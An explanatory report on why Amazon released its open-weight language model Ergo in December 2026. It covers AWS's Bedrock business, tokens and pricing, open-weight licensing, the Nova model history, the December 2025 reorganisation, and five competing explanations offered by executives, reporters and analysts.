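# Why Amazon released Ergo: its AI model strategy for business customers in December 2026

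## Amazon's cloud business and the release of Ergo

Ergo is a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Amazon released it on 1 December 2026 for software engineering and long office tasks that a program can do largely by itself. Anyone can download Ergo and run it on their own computers. This was surprising because Amazon's main AI business had been renting out computing power and selling access to other companies' models.

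### What Amazon Web Services sells

Amazon, best known as an online shop, also rents out computers through its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS). A company that wants to run a website or store its customer records can pay to use machines in AWS's data centres for as long as it needs them, instead of buying and housing its own. The industry calls this cloud computing. AWS also sells software that runs on those machines, such as databases, security tools and services for training and running AI models.

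Some of the largest customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, are AI companies. According to Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Amazon's main value to the AI industry for most of the time since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 has been as a data-centre host for companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amazon has earned billions of dollars from AI through AWS, but it has "seemed to be stuck on the sidelines" in developing models.

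Most businesses want to use an AI model rather than build one, and AWS offers them a service called Amazon Bedrock. A customer's software sends Bedrock a piece of text and the name of a model. Bedrock runs that model on AWS's computers and returns the answer, and AWS adds the charge to the customer's bill. An insurer could use one company's model to draft replies to complaints and another company's cheaper model to sort incoming post, both through the same account. If a better model comes out, the insurer can usually switch to it by changing little more than the model's name in its software.

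The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral among the companies whose models Bedrock offers, and points out that Amazon earns revenue whichever one the customer picks. Fortune (2024) compared the arrangement to Amazon's retail website, where outside merchants sell goods alongside Amazon's own.

This kind of marketplace depends on offering a wide range of models. AWS offered no OpenAI models until August 2025, and Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told GeekWire that AWS had probably lost some business as a result. AWS now sells OpenAI's GPT models as well as Claude.

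### Tokens, parameters and inference

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. A short, common word is usually one token, but a longer word may take several. A model might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", for example. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reported that AWS charges $1 for every million tokens a customer sends to Ergo and $3 for every million Ergo writes. A 75,000-word novel in English is roughly 100,000 tokens, so sending the whole book to Ergo would cost about ten cents.

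Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that determine what it writes. A much simpler model shows the idea. Suppose an estate agent estimates the price of a flat with the formula

price = *a* × floor area + *b*

Here *a* and *b* are the parameters. Training is the process of finding good values for them. A computer starts with a guess, compares the formula's estimates with the prices of flats that have already sold, and adjusts the two numbers until the errors are small. A language model is trained in broadly the same way, but it estimates which token comes next in a text and has far more parameters to adjust, about 1.1 trillion in Ergo's case.

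Inference is the use of a model after training, such as when a programmer pastes in an error message and the model suggests a fix. It doesn't change the model's parameters. The maker pays to train each version of a model once, but inference costs money every time someone uses it. Customers on Bedrock are buying inference.

### Agents and agentic coding

A simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent works through a task in many steps. It uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and checks each result before continuing. In its launch post for Ergo, Amazon (2026) gives the example of the model sorting a weekend's worth of customer support email by urgency from a single instruction. Agents tend to produce a lot of text. Gillin (2026) explains in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that this makes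 speed more important, since a delay at each step adds up over a long task.

In agentic coding, an agent does the software work. Typically, an engineer writes a design document that describes what a new feature should do. The agent reads the document, finds the parts of the existing program that need to change, writes the code, tests it, corrects its mistakes and returns a working feature.

In one of Amazon's demonstrations, Ergo used a 31-word prompt to write a web page for playing chess against the computer. The page handles awkward rules such as castling and en passant, and its computer opponent has several levels of difficulty. Amazon checked the rules with a standard test for chess programs, which counts every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth and compares the total with the known figure. (White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 sequences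 after one move each.) The counts matched exactly. Amazon chose the example, and chess programs are a very common programming exercise, so the demonstration shows what agentic coding is more than how well Ergo does it.

### Open-weight and closed models

Claude is a closed model. Its parameters stay on computers controlled by Anthropic or an authorised partner such as AWS. Customers send text and get text back without ever holding a copy of the model. If Anthropic retires a version of Claude, customers using that version have to move to another.

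The maker of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters as files that anyone can download. Amazon added two such models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, to Bedrock in August 2025. A hospital could run an open-weight model on its own servers so that patient records never leave the building. It could also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, on the hospital's own notes so that it handles medical shorthand better. Cloud services can also offer the same model to customers who would rather not run it themselves.

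An open-source model comes with its source code, architecture and training data, so developers can inspect how it was made and change any part of it (AWSInsider, 2025). The maker of an open-weight model publishes the parameters but may keep the rest private. People often use the two terms interchangeably, as Fortune (2026) does.

Someone who receives only the values of *a* and *b* in the estate agent's formula can price as many flats as they like, and can adjust the values if the estimates come out too high. But they can't tell from the values which sales were used to calculate them, or whether all those flats were in an expensive district. Similarly, a company that downloads an open-weight model can run and modify it, but can't fully check what data it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch.

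Open-weight models also differ from open-source software in their licences. By the usual definition, anyone may use open-source software for any purpose. The maker of an open-weight model can restrict how it is used, and Ergo's licence includes an acceptable-use policy. Amazon describes Ergo as "open-weights" and does not call it open-source.

### The release

Amazon announced Ergo on Tuesday 1 December 2026 in Las Vegas at re:Invent, AWS's annual customer conference. Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's AI models, custom chips and quantum computing work, introduced the model during the chief executive's keynote, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). *Amazon launches new AI model Ergo in pivot to business-first approach* (Euronews, 2026) dates the launch to Monday, but Amazon's own post is dated Tuesday, and *Amazon is entering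 the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) also reported it as Tuesday's news.

The audience does not seem to have expected the release. In *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*, the Chinese technology reporter 金 (2026) described a bewildered reaction in the hall. DeSantis then joked that nobody there had got up that morning expecting to go home with new model weights.

The team behind Ergo is called Frontier Model Research. It took its present place in Amazon when the chief executive, Andy Jassy, reorganised the company's AI work after the previous year's conference. Amazon announced at the time that DeSantis would run both models and chips, and that Pieter Abbeel would lead the research team, which builds the base model. Abbeel, an AI researcher, had co-founded Covariant, which makes AI for robots.

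From the first day, customers could use Ergo on Bedrock, where AWS runs the model and charges by the token, or in Kiro, AWS's tool for programmers. They could also download the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and run Ergo on their own hardware. For these customers, AWS supplied ready-made packages for vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open-weight models.

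Bedrock already had more than 100 open-weight models, but Ergo was the first that Amazon had built from scratch, as Gillin reported. Amazon's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026) lists Ergo beside a new chip system, a service that keeps AI agents within set limits, and many other products for businesses.

### Why the release was puzzling

Amazon already earns money when customers use other companies' models on Bedrock, so it has little obvious reason to add its own. When a customer moves a task from Claude to Ergo, AWS gains one sale and loses another. Amazon also risks annoying its suppliers. A TechCrunch report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), describes Ergo as a faster or cheaper option than Claude and GPT for some tasks, and AWS sells both. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, which makes Claude, and is now competing with it.

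DeSantis told the audience that Ergo was close to but "not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models". A customer who just wanted the most capable model would be better off with one from Amazon's suppliers.

A supermarket competes with its suppliers when it sells its own brand of coffee next to the famous ones. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Amazon often makes in-house versions of services that it offers customers. But the supermarket charges for its coffee. It is harder to explain why Amazon paid to develop Ergo and then released the weights for free, since a business can download them, run the model in its own data centre and never pay AWS for using it.

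Fewer customers can run Ergo themselves than can download it. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) warns that the model's size will make it difficult to run on a customer's own premises. If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights alone fill about 1.1 terabytes of memory, about as much as 70 ordinary laptops have combined. Amazon also tuned Ergo to run on its own chips, and TechCrunch found it "a little unclear" how easy the model would initially be to run elsewhere. Many businesses that like the idea of open weights may therefore rent Ergo from AWS. Large companies with their own data centres can still choose to run it themselves, an option Amazon gave them deliberately.

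### Was it a change of direction?

This raises the question of why Amazon built its own model and gave away the weights. It also raises the question of whether Amazon changed direction in doing so, as Euronews suggested when it called the launch a "pivot to business-first approach".

Businesses were AWS's customers long before Ergo, so the release was not a pivot in the sense of starting to court them. Amazon also already wanted to do more than host other companies' models. A year earlier, Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) described a company trying to define itself as more than a cheap place to run them. The article covered the launch of Nova Forge, a service that lets businesses add their own data at various stages of a model's training and is named after Nova, Amazon's earlier family of closed models. Booking.com, Reddit and Sony were among its first customers.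 Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told Axios that customers kept asking for a leading model that "just understands my data".

Before Ergo, Amazon had not published the weights of a large language model it had built for this kind of work. Whether the release is a new strategy or a new way of pursuing the old one depends a good deal on Amazon's reasons for it.

Amazon's executives have given some of those reasons in public, and reporters and analysts have proposed others. Amazon's actions are a useful check on what its executives say, because a company has an interest in how its motives look. Those actions include the models it released before Ergo, Ergo's design, the terms and prices it set, and its investments in data centres and partners. Test results show which jobs Ergo does well enough to sell, and surveys and usage figures show what businesses have been buying. There is least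 evidence about Ergo's own customers, because in the first days of December 2026 it was too early to know how many businesses would use the model or how many of those would run it outside AWS.

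## The reasons given by Amazon, reporters and analysts

Amazon's executives know why the company built Ergo, but they gave their reasons while trying to sell it. Reporters and analysts had to infer the reasons from outside. These accounts are good evidence of how Amazon wants customers and investors to see it and how informed outsiders interpret its behaviour, but they can't establish how much each reason mattered inside the company. DeSantis may be right that customers asked for an open-weight model, but Amazon might still have paid for one mainly to cut its own programming costs.

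### DeSantis on open models and China

DeSantis gave the fullest explanation, in his part of the keynote. He first said that access to a model's weights "puts you in control of AI". According to Mzekandaba, he then said that customers increasingly want to move work to open-weight models, but that only a few of those models are good enough for what most customers do, and that most of the companies that make them are in China. He said this made customers worry about "continuity of supply, security and new regulations".

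The worry about supply is mostly about future versions, because a business that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever happens between the United States and China. The maker might not release the next version openly, or an American business might not be able to get it. The security worry is that the maker could have trained the model to misbehave in certain situations. A buyer can't easily rule this out, because nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads code. The regulatory worry is that a government could forbid its contractors to use Chinese models, and they would then have to rebuild their products around another model.

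An American model helps most with regulation. It helps less with security, because Ergo's weights are no easier to read than a Chinese model's, so the customer is trusting Amazon instead of a company in China. DeSantis more or less acknowledged this when he said, as Millward reported, that customers wanted "a competitive open model from a partner they trust".

American open-weight models already existed. OpenAI's had been on Bedrock for more than a year, and Amazon's launch post compared Ergo with several others, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. DeSantis used the word "competitive" to claim that none of them was good enough to replace the best Chinese models.

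Amazon talked about demand for open models before it had a large one of its own to promote. In July 2026 Werner Vogels, its chief technology officer, told Fortune that customers wanted to know what data goes into a model, especially in fields such as healthcare, government and humanitarian work. He said of organisations that serve vulnerable people, "If they don't trust the system, they won't use it." His comments make it less likely that Amazon invented the demand when it launched Ergo. But the customers he described wanted to see the training data, and publishing a model's weights does not show it to them.

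### "Not quite as good"

DeSantis's admission that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the newest closed models is more credible than his praise for it, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Ergo's weaknesses. But he had little to lose by admitting this, because anyone can download Ergo and test it, and Amazon's own launch post shows the newest Claude and GPT models well ahead on the company's internal coding test. He also softened the admission by adding that Ergo was close to those models and "ahead of the best models from just a few months ago".

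DeSantis then made his main argument, that the frontier of AI, meaning the best that anyone can currently offer, is a combination of a model's capability, speed and cost. By that measure, he said, Ergo hits the "sweet spot" for most of what customers do with AI.

He had used the word "frontier" differently in June. Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported him saying then that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier". He hoped to close the gap within a year, using Amazon's custom chips and its own data. In December he still placed Amazon's new model behind the leaders, but he defined the frontier more broadly, and the model did well by that definition.

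A sceptic would say that he changed the definition because Amazon couldn't meet the old one. But a business that runs a million routine jobs each month does care about price and speed. The June interview suggests that Amazon was aiming to catch up with the best models. If so, "good enough and cheap" may be a better description of the Ergo that Amazon released than of its original plan.

DeSantis told the audience that Ergo costs "a fraction" of what models of similar ability cost, and Gillin quoted him as saying that "this isn't a promotion". He said the price would stand until Amazon found a way to lower it. Customers might well doubt that promise, since companies often charge little for a new product and raise the price once people depend on it. The open weights give the promise some backing, because a customer with enough hardware could run Ergo elsewhere if AWS started to charge more.

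### Diamant on choosing between Claude and Ergo

Amazon's engineers can use both Claude and Ergo. Ron Diamant, the chief architect of Amazon's Trainium chips, said they choose between them based on how long a task will take and how much it will cost.

The cost of a task can be very different from the price of a token, because a model with cheap tokens may write far more of them, or fail and have to start again. In an invented example, one model costs $1 per attempt and completes 65 of every 100 tasks, while a better one costs $5 and completes 85. For 100 tasks, the cheaper model saves $400 and leaves 20 more failures. It is the better buy if each of those failures costs less than $20 to find and fix.

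This makes the cheaper model attractive when a computer can check the result. If automatic tests catch every failure, the team can give all 100 tasks to the cheaper model for $100 and pass the 35 failures to the better one for another $175. That comes to $275, compared with $500 for using the better model throughout. But if an engineer has to spend an hour tracking down each mistake, the cheaper model soon costs more. Diamant's account is therefore plausible for a company with a lot of well-tested software, but would apply less well to work such as legal analysis, where mistakes are harder to spot.

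It is difficult to check how often Amazon's engineers actually choose Ergo. According to the launch post, Ergo is faster and slightly cheaper per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. A comparison with Claude would be more relevant to the choice that Diamant described.

The idea of choosing a different model for each job was already familiar at Amazon. Jassy said in 2024 that many of Amazon's own developers used Claude, while others used Llama, Mistral or models made in-house. According to Fortune (2024), this variety surprised him at first, but he concluded that "there is never going to be one tool to rule the world". On that view, Amazon needs Ergo to be the better buy for enough jobs, even if it doesn't beat Claude overall.

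### Bezos on building products

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, promoted the model in an X post that Herrera quoted: "Fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products." 金 treated Bezos's public backing and praise from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, as news in itself.

Bezos described what companies may do with Ergo, but not what Amazon gets from it. Herrera thinks Amazon expects companies to gain their advantage more from how they build AI into their work than from which model they choose. If so, a model that customers can change is worth more to them than a slightly better one that they can't. Amazon could also benefit more directly, since many companies that build Ergo into a product are likely to run it on AWS.

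### Context exhaust

DeSantis only touched on another reason to want open weights. The TechCrunch report that Slashdot reproduced discusses "context exhaust", the prompts and data that a business leaves with a model provider as a by-product of using its model.

An insurer that uses an agent to settle claims, for example, has to give it the insurer's rules, customers' letters and examples of earlier decisions. Staff then correct the agent's mistakes, and those corrections also go to the model. After a year, the provider's computers have handled a fairly complete description of how the insurer works. The insurer would reveal much less by asking a chatbot single questions. It might fear a leak, or that the provider will learn enough to sell its own claims service. Contracts can forbid a provider to keep or reuse such data, but the insurer has to trust the provider to comply.

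SiliconANGLE (2025) made a similar argument a year before Ergo. Its analysts wrote that the leading AI companies require businesses to move data into those companies' systems and so to "hand over their crown jewels". With open-weight models, a business can instead run the model where its data is stored, inside a private part of a cloud service. The analysts already counted AWS among the companies taking this approach, which is some evidence that Amazon was moving towards open weights before December 2026.

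How much Ergo helps keep a customer's data private depends on where the customer runs it. A business that installs it on its own machines shares no data with an outside provider. One that uses Ergo through Bedrock still sends its prompts to AWS, although it may already keep its records there. Since AWS also runs Claude for Bedrock customers, switching from Claude to Ergo within Bedrock may change little about who handles the data. The argument about context exhaust is therefore strongest for the few customers who can afford to run a very large model themselves.

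### What reporters made of the launch

Euronews called the launch a pivot in its English headline, but its other editions emphasized different points. The Spanish edition's *Amazon lanza Ergo, su nueva IA abierta para competir con DeepSeek* (2026) focused on competition with DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for cheap open-weight models. The Portuguese edition's *Amazon lança modelo de IA Ergo e aposta em estratégia empresarial* (2026) said that Amazon "bets on" a business strategy. The German edition's *Amazon startet KI-Modell Ergo* (2026) presented the model as an open "business flagship" for corporate customers.

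The summaries under these headlines are almost identical. They describe a model for businesses and software developers that also offers an alternative to Chinese models, at a time when the US is cracking down on Chinese technology. "Pivot" looks like one headline writer's choice of word, and it is weak evidence about Amazon's strategy because Amazon could have released such a model without changing direction.

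Most other outlets also wrote about China. Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) described the release as part of a technology race between the United States and China, and Moore (2026), in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*, linked it to fears of a global crackdown. 金, writing for Chinese readers, said Ergo was somewhat like "an American DeepSeek". This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reporters were covering the same keynote, in which DeSantis had brought up China himself, and may have been repeating Amazon's explanation.

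In Israel, קאהאן (2026) wrote in *בזמן שכולם מסתכלים על OpenAI ואנבידיה, אמזון בונה אימפריית AI משלה* that Amazon wanted to compete with cheap Chinese models and depend less on the chip maker Nvidia. The article covers Ergo together with a new chip system and an investment in automated research laboratories, and the goal of depending less on Nvidia fits the chips better than the model.

Fortune's account is the most detailed and puts much less weight on change than the other accounts do. Herrera says Amazon is "still determined" to do more in AI than host other firms' models, and wants to correct the impression that it has fallen behind. He considers none of the conference's announcements revolutionary. He thinks Amazon is betting on efficiency and low prices, which made it successful as a retailer, and is trying to answer investors' questions about an AI strategy that "has lacked some focus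 over the years".

Fortune had compared AWS's AI strategy with Amazon's retail business two years before Ergo. Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's new AI cloud strategy is ripped straight from the e-commerce playbook*, described AWS's AI plans in terms of low prices and a wide selection, and warned that it would take a long time to judge whether they worked. That description still fitted in 2026, which counts against the view that Amazon had changed its strategy. But reporters may also find the comparison convenient because it applies to nearly anything Amazon sells at a low price.

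Fortune and Euronews disagree less than their headlines suggest. Herrera also has a section on Amazon's "shifting" AI strategy, meaning its attempt to make its models, chips and agent services work together. Both outlets describe Amazon as selling to businesses and offering an alternative to Chinese models. Herrera gives reasons to think Amazon has wanted this for some time, and his account is better supported.

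### What analysts and partners said

The two analysts Herrera quotes were fairly unenthusiastic about Ergo. Gualtieri said the model "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". He sees it as an ordinary Amazon in-house product. Ergo gives customers an open-weight model that isn't Chinese, but Amazon continues to offer Chinese models too. Amazon would presumably stop selling those models if it regarded them as a serious danger to its customers, so it seems to be catering to a worry that only some customers have.

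Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thinks Amazon has decided to compete "on the cost side and on the efficiency side". He said it "had to take a step backwards to take more steps forwards", probably meaning that Amazon had put off trying to build the most capable model in order to build one that was cheap to run. This fits Ergo's pricing, but it fits less well with DeSantis's hope, six months earlier, of catching up with the leaders within a year.

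Companies that work with AWS or sell AI tools also commented. Chris Jangareddy, who works on AWS projects at the consulting firm Deloitte, called Ergo "a step in the right direction". Deloitte helps clients choose between open-weight and closed models, and in September 2026 it set up a practice that builds applications on open-weight ones. Sharan Gurunathan of Presidio, which installs and manages technology for other companies, told Millward that the release confirmed where the industry was going. Both firms can expect more work if open-weight models become popular.

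Presidio's experience also concerns much smaller models than Ergo. Gurunathan's team has been testing models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Ergo's size, and has found them useful for coding. It is starting an experiment in which about 50 of its heaviest AI users run small models on powerful laptops. Ergo is far too big to run on those laptops. Businesses that want to save money with small open-weight models may have no use for Ergo, even if they approve of Amazon's decision to release it.

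David DeSanto, chief executive of Anaconda, which makes software for AI developers, told Gillin that open models used to be much worse than closed ones but have become "really, really close on quality". If he is right, Amazon had a better reason to release an open-weight model in 2026 than two years earlier, because more customers would consider using one. It would also face more competition from other open models.

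### Five explanations and what each predicts

Amazon, reporters and analysts gave five explanations for Ergo. Some account for only one of Amazon's two decisions, to build the model and to publish its weights.

Amazon's preferred explanation is that customers wanted a competitive open-weight model from an American company. This accounts for both decisions. If it is right, businesses will move from Chinese models to Ergo, especially if they sell to governments or work in regulated industries. Some would have to accept weaker results, because Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on most of the public tests in Amazon's launch post. The explanation also implies that Amazon will keep releasing new versions with open weights, since customers who worry about supply need to know that there will be a next one. It would look weak if Bedrock customers kept using Chinese models about as much as before.

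DeSantis, Diamant, Herrera and Anderson give versions of a second explanation, that Amazon wanted to make work by agents cheaper and faster. If so, we would expect Amazon to have designed Ergo for speed even where this made it less capable, and to keep its price low. We would also expect customers to give routine jobs to Ergo and hard ones to Claude or GPT. But this explanation doesn't account for the free weights, because Amazon could have sold a cheap closed model on Bedrock. It had already done so with Nova, which Fortune described in 2024 as probably the cheapest option there.

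It is also possible that Amazon released Ergo to sell more computing. DeSantis did not give this as his reason, so it is an inference, though Herrera comes close to it when he writes that Amazon is trying to tie its services together. A flour company can profit from giving away recipes, because people who bake need flour. In the same way, businesses that adopt a free model need computers to run it on, and AWS rents them out. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, include Ergo in a review of the conference that is otherwise mostly about chips. (Annapurna is Amazon's chip-design unit.)

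Amazon particularly needs a model like Ergo to bring customers to its Trainium chips, because many AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and can't easily move their programs to other chips. Herrera points out that this reliance matters less for inference, where customers also care most about price. A business that uses Ergo on Bedrock gets the benefit of Trainium chips without writing any software for them.

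If selling computing was the main aim, Ergo should run better or more cheaply on Amazon's chips than anywhere else, and most of its users should rent it from AWS. Amazon should also want other companies' models to run well on its chips, because it earns money from the computing whichever model customers use. In the keynote, DeSantis promised that AWS would adapt its new chip system to models "built by Amazon or by our partners". The plan could fail if rival cloud companies ran Ergo cheaply on Nvidia's chips, because Ergo would then help sell their computing instead of Amazon's.

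A fourth explanation is that Amazon wanted to rely less on outside model makers. LeMagIT compares Amazon with Microsoft and writes that Amazon wants models of its own that are good enough for its needs and those of its customers. Diamant's remarks suggest that Amazon could do this by having its engineers use Ergo for jobs they would otherwise give to Claude. Having an alternative could also help Amazon negotiate prices with Anthropic, although no one at Amazon gave that as a reason. If this explanation is right, Amazon will use Ergo heavily, both internally and in its products, and will keep paying for the research team even if few outside customers want the model. Like the explanation about cheaper agents, this one gives Amazon little reason to publish the weights.

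The last explanation, Herrera's, is that Amazon wanted to reassure investors. It expected to spend $220 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in 2026, and investors want to know whether it can earn money from AI beyond renting out computing capacity. A free model attracts attention and lets outsiders check that Amazon can build one. If this was an important reason, executives should mention Ergo often when they talk to investors. But this explanation is hard to separate from the others, because investors would welcome a model that succeeded for any reason. A better test will come when Ergo falls behind and Amazon has to decide whether to pay for a successor, which it would have less reason to do if it mainly wanted publicity.

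## Amazon's AI models before Ergo

Euronews called Ergo's launch a "pivot to business-first approach", implying that Amazon's earlier models had put something else first. A new model could count as a pivot if it has a different kind of customer, does a different kind of work, or comes with different licensing terms. "Business-first" refers to the customer, so the most direct test is who the earlier models were for.

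### Titan and the first Nova models

In April 2023, Amazon announced Bedrock and a family of closed language models called Titan. By the end of that year, it was selling AWS business customers access to Titan through Bedrock. Even so, Goldman (2024) wrote in *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan* that people had spent nearly two years wondering when, or even if, Amazon would launch a competitive family of models.

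Amazon's plan also included consumers. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Amazon chose Rohit Prasad, who had worked on its voice assistant Alexa since 2013, to lead a group called Artificial General Intelligence (AGI). The term refers to AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Fortune (2025) described a scramble to build a language model that could help revive Alexa, with former Alexa executives in almost all the leadership jobs.

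The group's main product, Nova, came out at re:Invent in December 2024. According to Built In's *What Is Amazon Nova?*, the family had one text-only model, three that could also take in images and video, an image generator called Canvas, and a video generator called Reel.

Amazon sold Nova through Bedrock, as it had sold Titan. Fortune (2024) reported that customers could adapt the models with their own data, which Amazon hoped would attract companies building specialised applications. Amazon claimed that Nova was 75% cheaper than the best competing models, but Goldman wondered whether developers would think it good enough to switch.

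Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, so Goldman asked Prasad why it hadn't turned to Anthropic for new models. Prasad pointed to "urgent" needs inside Amazon. The Prime Video team wanted to produce recaps of past seasons, which requires a model that can understand video. The advertising team wanted a model that could generate video, and as far as Prasad knew, Anthropic didn't have one. Nova was also available to the team rebuilding Alexa. Fortune (2024) reported a few days later that Prasad's group was heavily involved in the new Alexa, which Amazon had announced in September 2023 but still hadn't released.

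Nova therefore had to serve AWS's business customers, Amazon's own departments and, indirectly, people who use smart speakers. Consumers had more influence on it than its place on Bedrock would suggest, though it was never mainly a consumer product.

Amazon also made much the same sales argument in 2024 as in 2026. DeSantis promoted Ergo by saying that speed and cost matter as well as capability. At the Nova launch, Jassy had said that "the cost of compute really matters" when companies use AI on a large scale, and that a capable model isn't enough if customers wait too long for its answers. Goldman thought Amazon had built Nova partly to avoid depending on Anthropic and partly to push prices down, and both reasons could apply to Ergo too.

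### Nova 2, Nova Forge and Nova Act

In December 2025 Amazon announced four Nova 2 models and two services, Nova Forge and Nova Act. The models included a speech model and Nova 2 Omni, which could take in text, images, video and speech and produce text and images. *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the most capable models, Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, as previews.

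Of Amazon's earlier products, Nova Forge is the closest to an open-weight model. A business can usually add its own knowledge to a closed model only after the maker has finished training it, and only if the maker offers fine-tuning. Fine-tuning works well for teaching a model a house style or a form layout, but less well for teaching it a whole specialist field. Training heavily on narrow material can also cause a model to lose some of its general ability.

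Forge lets customers start from an earlier point in a model's training. A large model usually goes through three stages of training. In pre-training it learns from an enormous amount of general material, in mid-training it learns from a smaller and more selective set, and in post-training it learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. According to Amazon's guide to Nova, Forge customers can use checkpoints from all three stages and mix their own data with data Amazon has selected.

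A drug company, for example, could continue training an early checkpoint on a mixture of its laboratory reports and Amazon's general material. The model would learn the company's chemistry from the reports, and the general material would help it keep its ability to write an ordinary email. The company could then have the model practise in a simulated environment, or "gym", that rewards it for completing tasks correctly.

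Forge met the demand Garman had described for a model that understands a company's data. The finished model runs on Bedrock. The drug company would have a model that no competitor had, but it would lose the model if it left AWS. Amazon called the method "open training", although the weights stayed closed.

Nova Act was Amazon's service for building agents that use a web browser. It ran on a version of Nova 2 Lite, one of the smaller models, that Amazon had trained further by trial and error. The agent worked out what was on a page, divided the job into steps, and clicked, typed and scrolled. It could copy a patient's details into an insurance claim form, for instance. Amazon reported that workflows built by early customers were 90% reliable. At that rate, a business that files 1,000 forms a day would have about 100 failures to find. The car rental company Hertz and the password manager 1Password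 were trying Nova Act, according to Axios.

Amazon already offered agents for business a year before Ergo. It also listed code generation among Nova 2's strengths and sold Kiro, a tool for programmers. But coding was one use among many, and Amazon had not built a model of its own mainly for coding.

Forrester, the research firm where Gualtieri works, reviewed the 2025 conference and called AWS "a grocery store for AI models", with Nova as "the store brand". Its analysts noticed that AWS promoted Nova for business uses and said much less about its $38 billion deal to run OpenAI's workloads. They also counted 18 open-weight models that AWS ran for customers on Bedrock, none of them made by Amazon.

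### The December 2025 reorganisation

On 17 December, about two weeks after that conference, Jassy announced the reorganisation that put DeSantis in charge of models and chips. DeSantis came from the cloud business, where he had led Amazon EC2, the service that rents out computers, when it launched in 2006. He had also managed Annapurna since Amazon bought it in 2015. Prasad, who had come from Alexa, was leaving the company.

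Jassy gave two reasons for the move in his message to staff, which Amazon published. He said Amazon often starts a business in whichever part of the company needs it first, and later moves it to where it can grow best. He also wanted to improve models, chips and cloud software together. Fortune's account suggests that reviving Alexa was one of the first needs for Amazon's language models. If so, Jassy was moving them from the part of Amazon that needed them first to people who had spent their careers selling computing to businesses.

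But Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025) reported that the whole AGI team, which looked after both Nova and the models behind Alexa, was joining the new organisation. Amazon had kept its consumer AI and changed who was in charge of it.

Abbeel took over the research team in the same reorganisation. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) dates the team's formation to 11 months before Ergo's release, or about January 2026. The organisational change that led to Ergo therefore came almost a year before the launch that Euronews called a pivot.

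### What happened to Nova in 2026

Nova had customers but not much prestige. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that roughly 50,000 customers were using Nova 2. Amazon's figure doesn't show how much each customer used the models or whether Nova had replaced a competitor's models. That month, DeSantis admitted that Amazon's models were not at the frontier for "the very largest, most demanding workloads", but he did not say that Nova was bad at everyday jobs.

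Amazon then began to cut back. It closed its AGI Lab. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* says Amazon had founded the lab in 2024 after acquiring the start-up Adept. In July, Amazon also cut jobs in the wider AGI group. On 28 July, Business Insider reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon was winding down most of its main Nova models, including Omni and Premier at the top of the range, as well as Canvas and Reel.

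Existing customers could still use these models, but developing them was no longer a priority. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some staff called this new status "KTLO", short for "keep the lights on". Amazon was moving the resources to Abbeel's team, which was expected to have a new flagship model ready for re:Invent.

In response, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the company was "continuing to invest in and support the Nova models our customers rely on today", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*. This is consistent with Business Insider's account, because Amazon could invest in some Nova models while neglecting others.

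Amazon's guide to Nova supports both accounts. The version of 22 October 2026 leaves out Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel. It still lists Nova Micro, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro, along with Forge, Act and a model that helps search engines match text, images and sound. It also lists Nova 2.5 Sonic, a speech model with better reasoning than the previous version. Amazon was therefore still developing at least part of Nova a few weeks before it released Ergo, but it had given up on Nova as a complete range that could compete with OpenAI and Google in everything from text to video.

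Business Insider had also reported that the new flagship might use the Nova name. If Amazon had called it Nova 3, the launch might have looked more like the next step in a series, even with the same model and licence.

### Nova 2 and Ergo compared

| | Nova 2 (December 2025) | Ergo (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Businesses and developers on AWS | Businesses and developers, on AWS or elsewhere |
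| Purpose | General use, including documents, customer service, speech, images, video, code and agents | Software engineering and long office tasks done by agents |
| Weights | Closed, though Forge customers can train their own versions | Open for anyone to download |
| Price | Paid use on Bedrock; Amazon's announcement promised "industry-leading price-performance" but gave no figures | $1 per million tokens sent and $3 per million written on Bedrock; free to download |
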